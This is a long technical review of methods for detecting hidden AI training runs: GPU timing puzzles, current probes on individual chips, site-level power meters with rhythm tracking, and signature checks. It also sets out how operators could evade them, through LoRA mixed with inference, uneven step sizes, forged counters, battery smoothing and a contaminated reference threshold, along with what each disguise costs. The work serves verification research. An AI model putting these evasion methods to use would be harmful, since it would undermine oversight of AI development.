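The read path looks like the hardest of the three. A signature proves which device sent a reading, but if the firmware has already changed the number, the device will sign the false one. Current chips are a poor basis for securing this path. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that the H100 has no sealed log, and that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The chip's confidential-computing mode, which isolates work from the rest of the machine, does not solve the problem either, because Nvidia does not intend it to resist advanced physical attacks.

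### Asking the chip to do something

Monfared and colleagues therefore assume that both the host and the GPU may report false data, and ignore the counters. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response. A chip that is busy with something else should respond late, and the operator cannot produce a correct answer without doing the work. Each puzzle includes fresh random data so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

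Three of the four probes measure competition for the chip's processing units. The first requires the GPU to find an input whose hash falls below a target. The GPU can do this only by trial and error, so the time varies a lot and the verifier needs many samples. The second is a long chain of calculations that the GPU must do in order, which makes the time much more predictable. The third multiplies two large matrices, which uses the same arithmetic units that AI models use. The verifier can check the product by multiplying it by a random vector, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole multiplication. In tests on an H100 and an older T4, language models running on the same chip delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more.

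The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for a hash that depends on that data and a new random number. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds and were easy to tell apart. A model with 72 billion weights was too large to fit in memory alongside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and caused a clear delay.

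These probes detect a busy chip or a full memory, but they do not identify training. All the competing work in the experiments was inference. The probes could expose an operator who falsely claims that a chip is idle, but an operator who claims to be serving users could plausibly attribute any delay to that work. Monfared and colleagues also set no thresholds and report no false-alarm rates. They propose using tiny rounding differences to confirm the model of the GPU, but this cannot identify the individual chip, so a spare of the same model could answer instead.

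The probes impose a considerable burden. The three processing probes run continuously, which increases power draw, occupies memory and slows legitimate work. The memory probe uses almost no power because it runs only occasionally, and Monfared and colleagues call its effect on speed negligible. That can be true only for models that fit in the remaining memory, because the probe takes up 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Even so, the memory probe alone would not necessarily stop a large developer from training. The weights, gradients and optimizer state of Llama 3.1 405B come to 7.29 terabytes, which would fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes of about 365 chips, and Meta had 16,384. Training would also need room for intermediate results and would probably be slower.

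Rahman has since turned to measurements from outside the chip. His follow-up project, described in Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, responds to the risk that an operator could forge the nine counters through Nvidia's software or the operating system. Its budget includes a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic-field sensors and a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in the cable it surrounds.

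## Can a power sensor outside the operator's control show it?

A chip's firmware can report any number, but the chip still has to draw current through its supply. A verifier that measures that current with its own sensor doesn't have to trust the chip or the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator would have to change the work itself substantially to defeat such a sensor.

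This approach requires physical access to the site. Baker and colleagues would put the sensors in housings that reveal tampering and have inspectors open a random sample. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could check the total metered power against the heat the building gives off. The operator worries that a device beside its chips might be built for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple design, that the operator scan the devices and take some apart, and that inspectors read the logs on site under escort.

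Gargiulo and Kulp write that an observer can use this channel "without the operator's cooperation". An observer can take readings without that cooperation, but could hardly install the probe without it. Gargiulo and Kulp say later in the paper that a probe requires access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

The number of sensors depends on how close they are to the chips. The 150-megawatt Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has 83,000 GPUs in racks of 36. Its five buildings have four halls each, with three main switchboards per hall. The site would need 83,000 sensors at one per chip, about 2,300 at one per GPU rack, or 60 at one per switchboard, where each sensor would cover about 1,400 chips. Researchers have tested sensing at the chip level and, only in simulation, at the site level.

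### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. They ran 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, in four ways each: inference, training all the weights, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each optimizer update. They recorded each combination ten times, reloading the model each time. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

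The coil responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 per second, so the recordings don't show how much power the chip draws on average. The classifier also ignores the size of the signal. It therefore can't depend on training using more power than inference. This is an advantage because an operator can easily change how much power inference uses.

The classifier uses 30 features of each recording. Twenty-two describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and eight describe its timing, such as how regularly a pattern repeats and how much of the time the current is quiet. One random forest decides whether the work is AI, and a second decides whether AI work is training or inference. Gargiulo and Kulp got their main result by testing the classifier on models whose recordings they had held back. It was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing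 "training".

They also report an F1 score of 0.955, averaged equally over the three classes. F1 combines missed cases and false identifications. The score is slightly below the accuracy, which suggests that the classifier did a little worse on the two smaller classes, inference and non-AI work. Errors on these classes matter most to an honest operator because they include the false alarms.

### The quiet moment in each step

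The optimizer update appears in the signal as a short, deep dip. During the forward and backward passes, the current fluctuates strongly and fairly evenly. During the update, the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, and the fluctuations shrink. Gargiulo and Kulp measure the depth of the dip as 1 minus the ratio of the lowest 20-millisecond average to the typical level. The forward and backward passes score close to 0. In a set of LoRA recordings, the typical score was 0.68, so the signal fell to about a third of its usual strength. Because the coil does not pick up steady current, the dip shows that the current became smoother, not necessarily that the chip drew less of it.

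A chip's signal is quiet both when the chip is idle and during an optimizer update. The idle signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 cycles per second, whereas the signal during an update lies mainly below 10,000 cycles per second.

Almost all of the signal in AI work lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differ most clearly below 200. These frequencies are far lower than the chip's rate of more than a billion sequential operations per second, probably because the supply current reflects the combined activity of the whole chip, which changes only when the chip moves from one large piece of work to the next. For example, a forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 tokens takes about 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP, or 0.16 seconds at 400 trillion FLOP per second. The model has 32 layers, so each takes about 5 milliseconds, and a pattern that repeats with every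 layer would appear near 200 cycles per second. The backward pass does twice the work per layer, so its pattern would appear near 100.

A verifier could use a much slower instrument. Accuracy was still 94.6 per cent when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, which is slower than an ordinary computer sound card.

The experiment's main weakness is that all the recordings came from one H200. In Kimpson's test, a classifier fitted to these recordings flagged every window of prefill as training, which suggests the result may not carry over to another installation. The inference recordings are forward passes with the same batch size as training, and they contain no decode. This makes the comparison strict in one way, since prefill is the part of inference most like training, but it leaves out work that a chatbot's chips do for much of the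 day. The recordings also contain no gradient exchange, because the chip trained alone.

The H200 in the test was also unusually easy to reach because it was a plug-in card with its own power cable. Chips in large clusters usually get their power through the board they sit on. Baker and colleagues warn that measuring single chips precisely may require changing the server's design to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. A sensor this close may also reveal details of the operator's model.

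### What reaches the site's meter

A meter at the switchboard avoids most of these difficulties, but much of the signal is lost before it reaches the meter. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, explains that a GPU's power can change within microseconds, but its power supply holds the current it draws from the grid steady for one or two mains cycles. Facility-level changes therefore take at least about 50 milliseconds. That would blur most of the detail that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses, though the slow rhythm of a large job should remain visible.

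There is some evidence that it can. Cheerla describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, that contained a data-centre cycle repeating about 0.40 times per second. It was first mistaken for a grid stability problem but turned out to come from the computing load. This shows that such a rhythm can reach the grid, though not that training caused this one. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also uses real power traces from training sites and finds slow cycles strong enough to study for their effect on generators.

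### Following a rhythm that wanders

A regular rhythm in a noisy signal is easy to find when its period is constant. In training, the period varies because one overheating GPU or congested cable slows the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports of such faults cutting training speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. They borrowed a five-step method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes.

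1. **Cut up the recording.** The verifier takes five minutes of power readings, at 20 a second, and subtracts the average. It divides them into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. **Measure the frequencies.** For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a map with time along one axis and frequency along the other.
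3. **Turn strength into contrast.** It divides each value by the median for the same frame and takes the natural logarithm. A typical frequency scores 0, and one ten times stronger than the median scores 2.3. This stops a general rise in power from looking like a rhythm.
4. **Find the best path.** A path picks one frequency in each frame. It earns the contrast at every point it visits and pays a penalty of 1 for each frequency step it moves between frames.
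5. **Compare with a threshold.** If the best path's average score is high enough, the verifier declares training.

Written as a formula, the score is

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*j*, *k*(*j*)) − *λ* Σ |*k*(*j*) − *k*(*j*−1)| ]

where *N* is the number of frames, *k*(*j*) is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame *j*, *L* is the contrast there, *λ* is the penalty, set to 1, and the maximum is over all possible paths.

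The penalty separates a wandering rhythm from noise. Suppose a rhythm has a contrast of 2.3 and moves up by one step, or 0.0625 cycles per second. Following it subtracts 1 from the path's score once and adds 2.3 in every later frame, so the best path follows it. Moving to a single bright spot three steps away and back would subtract 6 and add only 2.3, so the best path leaves it out. Inference produces many bright spots, but they don't join up into a path.

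The Viterbi algorithm always finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths, using fewer than 20,000 comparisons. For each frequency in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths to the next frame.

Every recording has a best path, even pure noise, so detection depends on the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues simulated sites without a large training run and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1 per cent of those sites exceeded. One inference example they plot scored 0.73.

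### How well it works in simulation

The simulated site has one dominant job that accounts for 90 per cent of peak AI power, along with four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs. The tracker has to tell whether the dominant job is training or inference. It detected every training run both when the rhythm was steady and when it typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. It detected 99 per cent at a typical drift of 0.8 and 96 per cent at 1.5, though both drifts are far larger than an honest operator's run should produce. For a job with one step a second, a slowdown of 10 to 40 per cent moves the rhythm by 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second.

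Kimpson and colleagues compared it with two tests that look for a rhythm at a fixed frequency. The simpler one searches for a single tall peak in the spectrum. It detected 98 per cent of runs when the rhythm did not drift, 59 per cent when it drifted by 0.1 and 23 per cent at 0.4. This test is sensitive because it divides the spectrum into strips only about 0.02 cycles per second wide, so even a little drift spreads the peak over several strips. The other, a standard statistical test for a pure tone, never detected more than 3 per cent of runs. It works only if the rhythm stays in time for the full five minutes, and the ordinary variation between training steps is enough to prevent that.

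These false-alarm rates are more manageable than those for individual chips, because each meter produces one result for everything behind it. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a meter checked every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day, and 60 switchboard meters would raise about 170. Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence from successive windows, which cut false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. The method guarantees a low rate only if errors in different windows are independent. At a real site they might not be, because a permitted job with a steady rhythm might run for weeks and cause the same error repeatedly.

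A larger limitation is that every trace came from a computer model. The training half of the model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Its profiles agree in general shape with public power traces, but nobody outside the companies could compare them with measurements from a whole facility. The model treats a training step as one high level of power followed by one low level, plus noise. Real training can be more complicated. For example, *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* mentions faster fluctuations, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, during the high-power part of the cycle.

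The inference half is the weaker one. Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and took the sensible precaution of making inference noisy, with more total fluctuation in the relevant band than training has, but they also gave it no steady rhythm. They calculated that an ideal test that knew the exact statistics of both kinds of trace would make no mistakes, so the two are completely separable in the simulation. The tracker's 96 to 100 per cent therefore shows that it can find nearly all of a difference that the model contains. It is still unknown whether real sites differ as clearly.

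A hidden run might also use a much smaller share of the site's power. A run that used a tenth of the power at a site otherwise full of inference would produce a fainter rhythm, and the simulations did not include such a run.

### Steps that are too slow

The tracker searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, so it covers training steps lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Meta's six-second steps for Llama 3.1 405B, at 0.16 cycles per second, fall outside that range. Steps that long may not be unusual, since *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds for training steps. The tracker might still have detected Llama's run, though nobody has tested this, because an abrupt on-off cycle also produces weaker signals at multiples of its basic frequency, here 0.33 and 0.49 cycles per second.

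Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. They argue that an operator who moved its rhythm below the band would have to use larger batches, which make learning less efficient beyond a certain size. But Meta chose its step length for ordinary engineering reasons, so some frontier runs may fall below the band without any extra loss of efficiency. Searching the lower frequencies therefore looks like a necessary part of the design.

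### The simplest meter that would do

The meter can be basic. Kimpson and colleagues found that it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second, and to 32 per cent when each reading was averaged over a full second, even at 20 readings a second.

One-second averages hide a rhythm of exactly one cycle per second. Each average covers one complete cycle, so the high and low parts cancel and every reading is the same. In general, averaging over *τ* seconds multiplies the amplitude of a rhythm of *f* cycles per second by |sin(π*fτ*)/(π*fτ*)|. When *f* is 1, this factor is 0 for one-second averages and 0.64 for half-second averages.

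A sensor that takes two readings a second can properly capture only rhythms of up to one cycle per second. A faster rhythm shows up at a false frequency (1.3 cycles per second appears as 0.7), and the tracker detects it there. Many real meters filter out such false signals, and a meter with this filtering would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

The meters that data centres already have may be too slow. Meta's power-management system reads its equipment's power draw every one to three seconds and averages the readings over seven seconds. Even a cloud provider that trusts its own meters and only wants to check its tenants might have to buy faster ones.

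The wiring between the chips and the meter must also let the rhythm through. In the simulations, removing half of the swing near the training frequency barely affected detection, but removing 90 per cent or more cut it to between 45 and 63 per cent. Grid companies have begun to limit these swings. Cheerla reports that the American utility Southern Company allows a large site at most 10 megawatts of variation in each narrow band of frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. A site within that limit could still produce a rhythm of several megawatts, which might well be detectable. If the operator instead uses a battery to remove the rhythm entirely, Kimpson and colleagues suggest metering the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

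### Other loads with the same rhythm

A power meter detects a repeating schedule, and some other work besides training also has one. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with simulated loads of known type. They gave the verifier three classifiers that combined several measurements of each trace, rather than the tracker alone. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. The table shows the results for less ordinary loads.

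| Simulated load | Is it training? | Traces classed as training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training steps whose updates the chip discards | No | 100% |
| Calculating gradients without updating the weights | No | 97–100% |
| Non-AI program with a similar cycle | No | 100% |
| Cycle in the chips' power management | No | 100% |
| Inference with requests arriving in regular bursts | No | 100% |
| Training that makes up half of the load | Yes | 100% |
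| Training with a drifting, slipping rhythm | Yes | 47–100% |

Kimpson and colleagues designed these loads to resemble training, and in their model the first is identical to it, so the figures don't measure how often such loads occur. They do show a limit that no better classifier can overcome, because any method that uses only the power trace must treat two kinds of work alike if they produce the same trace. Even a fast probe on the chip would not expose the first load, because the chip performs the optimizer update before throwing the result away.

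An operator hiding a training run has no reason to fake evidence of one, so the practical worry is that a verifier will mistake permitted work with a regular power pattern for training. A chip's power management can create such a pattern. Kimpson and colleagues measured a power-management cycle on an A100, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, whenever the chip's load varied. The cycle in Dominion's records, at 0.40 per second, lies in the same range, so a verifier could not distinguish the two by frequency alone. Across a large site, the cycles of separate chips should mostly cancel. Prefill-only servers and overnight batch jobs could be harder to tell from training, because their chips may run in sync.

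Gravitational-wave astronomers list the rhythms that their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could do the same for each data centre, but an operator who knew the list could move its training rhythm to a listed frequency. Rhythms are also harder to interpret at sites that may legally do some training, because a small permitted fine-tuning job produces a rhythm too, and the tracker can't show which job produced it or how large that job is.

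Baker and colleagues therefore treat workload classification as a supplement to other checks. It can't establish which model an operator trained or whether a declared run was genuine, but inspectors could use an alarm from a site meter to decide where to install closer sensors or which execution records to examine. A verifier that already has a declaration can also check whether the power trace matches recordings of the declared work, which does not require recognising training in general.

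## Can an operator disguise training, and what does the disguise cost?

Most of the detection rates so far are for training that nobody tried to hide. An operator can disguise training by mixing it with permitted work, slowing it down or reshaping it, shrinking the optimizer update, varying the timing of the steps, forging the readings, or smoothing the power with batteries. Most of these methods make training slower or less effective. A verifier needs to know how much a disguise costs as well as how often it works, because an operator may give up on one that triples the price of a run.

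### Five rounds against the chip's counters

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote 20 families of disguise to defeat their classifier. In each round, they targeted its current weaknesses, then refitted it with recordings of the new disguises. After it was refitted with recordings of a family, the classifier recognised that family 100 per cent of the time. To see how it handled unfamiliar disguises, they left out one family at a time, refitted the classifier to everything else, and tested it on the missing one.

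| Round | New disguises | Caught before refitting | Caught after refitting, family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the work over up to eight chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
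| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Averaged over the left-out families, the classifier caught 95.2 per cent of disguises designed from the outside. The average falls to 92.2 per cent with the two "white-box" families of round 5, whose designer could examine the classifier's internals. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2 per cent, but that is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection.)

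An operator with a new idea would face the rates in the "before refitting" column, because the verifier would not have seen anything like it. Those rates improved by round 4, perhaps because the new disguises mostly recombined old ones. They fell sharply again in round 5, when the best white-box disguise escaped 94 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The risk may be more ordinary than that, because one of the protections they ask for is proof that the operator's machine is running the agreed monitoring software, and an owner who hosts that software may well find a way to study it.

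The results for several GPUs matter most, since nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. The classifier scored 99.6 per cent or better on these, but there were only four families of multi-GPU disguise. All were adapted from the round 3 disguises, so its training data always included close relatives of the family being tested. Rahman and Tajdari also wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and did not test any written in custom low-level code for the chip.

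Some disguises showed up in the machine's total power draw. In tests on a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket, four families of disguise made the main processor work so hard that the machine drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work. A verifier with both the GPU's counters and an external meter would have noticed the larger gap.

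Rahman and Tajdari write that mixing and padding are not economically viable at frontier scale, but they did not measure how much their disguises slowed training and leave that to future work.

### The smallest update is the hardest to find

Gargiulo and Kulp ran four disguises on the H200 and used the current probe to make 170 recordings of each across their 17 models. They fitted the classifier to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings when the held-out disguise reshaped the optimizer update, slowed the chip down, or mixed training with inference.

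The fourth disguise combined LoRA with a lot of inference. The classifier caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time (a 95 per cent interval across the models). The white-box version of this disguise was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, at 43 per cent. LoRA changes so few weights that the update takes up only about 1 per cent of a five-second recording, and the classifier's features describe the recording as a whole.

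Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single short dip with the frequencies typical of an optimizer update. Detection rose to at least 98 per cent. This result is weaker evidence than the others because they designed the rule after seeing the disguise and tested no disguise that took the rule into account. The rule added no false alarms on the recordings used to set its threshold, but on held-out recordings it raised the false-alarm rate by about 2.5 percentage points for the classifier trained on other disguises. At a site with 9,900 permitted chips, that would mean roughly 250 more false flags in every round of checks.

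Fitting a classifier to disguises can also cause false alarms. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings, which included three runs in which training and inference shared a GPU. The version fitted to disguises caught all three runs but also flagged every window of permitted prefill. The version fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4 per cent of prefill windows and missed one of the three runs completely.

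The four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models that Gargiulo and Kulp timed, so a training run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips.

These figures may overstate the cost of mixing for a large AI company, because they include the inference as a cost even though a company with real users would have had to run it anyway. Such a company would mainly need to spread its training over more chips, which it might already own for serving customers.

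LoRA limits what a model can learn because it trains only a small set of added weights, and a measure of speed does not capture this drawback. It is commonly used to adapt existing models but is poorly suited to building new ones. LoRA, the disguise that worked best, is therefore a bigger problem for rules on modifying models than for rules on large training runs.

### An uneven rhythm

To disguise training from the site's power meter, the operator has to hide the regular rhythm of the training steps. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing this at various strengths, 46 cases in all. Simple tests that look for a fixed frequency did badly, and one disguise hid 88 per cent of five-minute windows from them without slowing training. The tracker that follows a drifting rhythm caught at least 95 per cent of windows in 43 of the 46 cases.

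Pausing at random between steps hid at most 24 per cent of windows from the tracker, and training took 2.6 times as long. Mixing the run with other jobs hid nothing, but the simulation gave the freed-up power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, so it did not test hiding a run among inference jobs.

Only one approach hid most windows, which was to make the steps very uneven in size. Its strongest form hid 73 per cent. The chips never sit idle under this disguise, so it costs no speed, but they learn less from the same data. Kimpson and colleagues explain the loss with a standard formula:

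progress per step = *B* / (*B* + *N*)

Here *B* is the amount of data in the step and *N* is the "noise scale", which reflects how much the weight changes computed from individual examples differ. A step makes half the progress of an ideal step when *B* equals *N*, and 80 per cent when *B* is four times *N*, so four times the data produces only 1.6 times the progress. When step sizes are very uneven, much of the data goes into large, inefficient steps.

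To measure the loss, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The strongest form of the disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after they tuned the training settings for it. A second form needed 267 per cent more and hid only 55 per cent of windows. The extra computation needed at frontier scale is uncertain, because the formula had predicted only 163 per cent for the second form and gives anything from 53 to 184 per cent depending on the noise scale.

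A verifier can detect a run that lasts for weeks even if the disguise hides 73 per cent of its windows. Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence over time by calculating, for each window, the share *p* of permitted windows that would score at least as high, then multiplying a running total by 1/(2√*p*). A window with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a typical permitted window, with a *p* of 0.5, multiplies it by 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, which keeps the false-alarm rate for a whole run below 0.1 per cent if the windows are independent. Of 200 simulated runs with the strongest disguise, the test caught 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day.

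Running the test for longer would catch few of the remaining runs. In 25 of the 200 runs, the windows looked so much like permitted work that the total did not grow on average, and the test could run for months without an alarm. Whether a run escaped detection depended largely on its basic rhythm, which the simulation picked at random. An operator has some control over that rhythm and, under the study's assumptions, knows exactly how the detector works. If an operator chose the rhythm to avoid detection, the share of runs caught would probably fall below 87 per cent. The detector also has some room for improvement, since a version of the tracker that adds up the evidence from all possible paths raised detection of the strongest disguise from 28 to 36 per cent of windows.

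### Disguises that cost almost no computation

Forging the readings does not slow training, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that refitting does not help against false input. Kimpson and colleagues write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant read paths needed to prevent forgery do not yet exist. For now, the detection rates for counters therefore apply to tenants of a cloud provider, not to owners of the hardware.

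Forging counters does not change an external power meter's readings, but using a battery might. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate power storage, though they acknowledge that enough of it would remove the rhythm from those readings.

The disguise would also be cheap. *EasyRider*, by a Stanford team, describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that cost about $3,500 to build, or $0.35 per watt. At that rate, a unit for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25 per cent of the rack's estimated price of $3.7 million. The team expects the battery cells to last at least a decade. The disguise would not look suspicious either, because *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems and remedies, recommends both smoothing on the GPU and storage in the rack.

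A battery sized for the grid's purposes might not hide training completely. *EasyRider*'s design weakens a fluctuation in proportion to its frequency. By its formula, a rhythm of one cycle per second would shrink about 63-fold, which would reduce the 28-megawatt swing in the paper's example of a 50,000-chip job to about 0.45 megawatts. The battery would also shrink the other fluctuations at the site, and the tracker measures only how far a rhythm stands out from them, so it might still detect training with a precise meter, though nobody has tested this.

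Metering between the battery and the chips is more reliable, but it requires many more meters if the batteries are inside the racks. At the Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe, the verifier would need about 2,300 meters instead of 60.

### Is twice the computation expensive?

The studies express the overhead of a disguise in different ways. The table converts losses of speed into extra chip-time, so a disguise that halves training speed is listed as needing 100 per cent more chip-time.

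| Disguise | Tested with | Caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaping the update | Current probe | 100% | 39–126% more chip-time |
| Slowing the chip down | Current probe | 100% | 64–72% more chip-time |
| Mixing with inference | Current probe | 99–100% | 93–128% more chip-time |
| LoRA mixed with inference | Current probe | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | 51–226% more chip-time |
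| Random pauses, most effective case | Site meter, simulated | 76% of windows | 159% more chip-time |
| Uneven steps, strongest form | Site meter, simulated | 27% of windows, 87% of runs within a day | 81–93% more computation |
| Forged readings | Chip counters | Not detectable from the counters | Little or no computation |
| Power storage | Site meter | Not tested | Under 1.25% of the rack's price |

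Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding training from a power meter slows it considerably. The 10,000 chips that could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month would need just under two months if the operator used uneven steps to disguise the run. That delay might deter a company racing its competitors, but a government that wanted a secret model might consider it modest.

The extra computation also helps a verifier that tracks chip-hours. If the verifier has accounted for 95 per cent of that cluster's work over 90 days, about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained. If hiding the training adds 93 per cent to the computation, the operator can fit only about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP of useful training into that remainder. A disguise that adds no computation, such as storage, would leave the whole amount available.

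### Checking for the declared work instead

A classifier built to detect training has to recognize it under every possible disguise. Scher and Thiergart proposed that the verifier instead record the signal of each permitted workload and raise an alarm at anything that doesn't match. The operator then has to make training look like a specific permitted workload, which should be harder than making it look unlike training.

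In November 2026, Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of such a signature check with an external sensor. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The hidden work included training that alternated with inference, training that ran alongside inference as a second program, and training with irregular timing, padding or a lower power limit.

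The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the recordings at random and scores each five-second window by how quickly the divisions separate it from the rest. Unusual windows separate sooner. Kimpson fitted the detector only to declared work, then used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 per cent of their windows exceeded. These two sets of recordings form the reference.

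The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows under every disguise, though it was built without any examples of training. On a separate test day, it ran continuously while Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. It caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

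An ordinary classifier fitted to labelled recordings from the same GPU also caught all 188 episodes. The signature check has the advantage of needing no examples of training or of disguises, since classifiers did badly when their examples differed from the data they had to classify. One fitted to separate recordings, which Kimpson made to Gargiulo and Kulp's design, flagged only 0.6 per cent of the windows in the hardest hidden run.

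An alarm means that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Such a monitor suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. Kimpson compares its alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which inspectors ask about before accusing anyone. The monitor would suit a cloud provider less well, because its customers can run whatever they like.

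The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because the test day contained less than half an hour of declared decode. There were no alarms in that time, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. Permitted and hidden work also had similar scores. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68 and hidden or undeclared ones from 0.66 to 0.71, with the threshold at 0.629. The few declared windows whose scores overlapped with those of hidden work came at the very start of a run.

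### When the reference is wrong

The verifier has to record the reference on the operator's own chips, so mistakes and sabotage are both possible. Kimpson distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms.

Leaving a workload out of the reference entirely causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. That makes the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice at once and could go back to record the missing workload.

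The silent failure comes from a less obvious mistake. Kimpson fitted the detector to decode alone but set the threshold using recordings of both decode and idling. Idling differed from the decode data, so it scored high and pushed the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, just as a working monitor would.

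An operator can produce the same result deliberately by training while inspectors make the reference. Training in about 5 per cent of the recordings is enough, because the threshold is the score that 5 per cent of them exceed, and it would then sit among the training scores. If the recordings used for fitting contain training, the detector also learns to treat it as normal. Kimpson likens the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

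Inspectors can test a monitor that raises no alarms by running some training themselves. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17 per cent. However, the test can miss subtler faults. When a little training had contaminated the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run completely. The test training therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as a real disguise would, so inspectors still need to anticipate disguises to some extent.

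Recording a good reference would take time. In an exploratory check, a short reference from one day flagged 29 per cent of decode on other days, so Kimpson advises recording over several sessions. Inspectors would have to witness every session and repeat the work whenever the operator declared something new. A company that serves many models and updates its software often might find this hard to accept. Kimpson did not test how the effort grows with the number of declared workloads.

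### Are defenders favoured?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". A good argument for this is that a training run lasts for weeks and the operator has to stay hidden throughout, whereas the verifier needs only one reliable detection. If a disguise escapes detection in 57 per cent of checks and the checks are independent, it has about a 6 per cent chance of surviving five checks and practically none of surviving a hundred. If the verifier uses several kinds of sensor, the disguise also has to work against all of them at once.

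The argument depends on that independence, though. A disguise that fools a detector in one window may fool it in the next for the same reason, as the 25 simulated runs that never triggered an alarm show. Rahman and Tajdari's figure of 43 per cent is an average over three variants of one disguise. If the classifier caught one variant nearly every time and another almost never, that average would not describe its detection rate for either.

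The experiments also tested the detectors against weak opponents. In each study, the same researchers built the detector and designed the disguises, and only Rahman and Tajdari, in their last round, adapted the disguises to a detector's inner workings. Kimpson and colleagues did not adapt their disguises to their signature check, and they tested them one at a time. They also left out training that abandons regular synchronisation and LoRA mixed with inference, which had been the hardest disguise for the other two detectors. A state, or a company with hundreds of engineers who know the hardware well, could try far more than these studies did.

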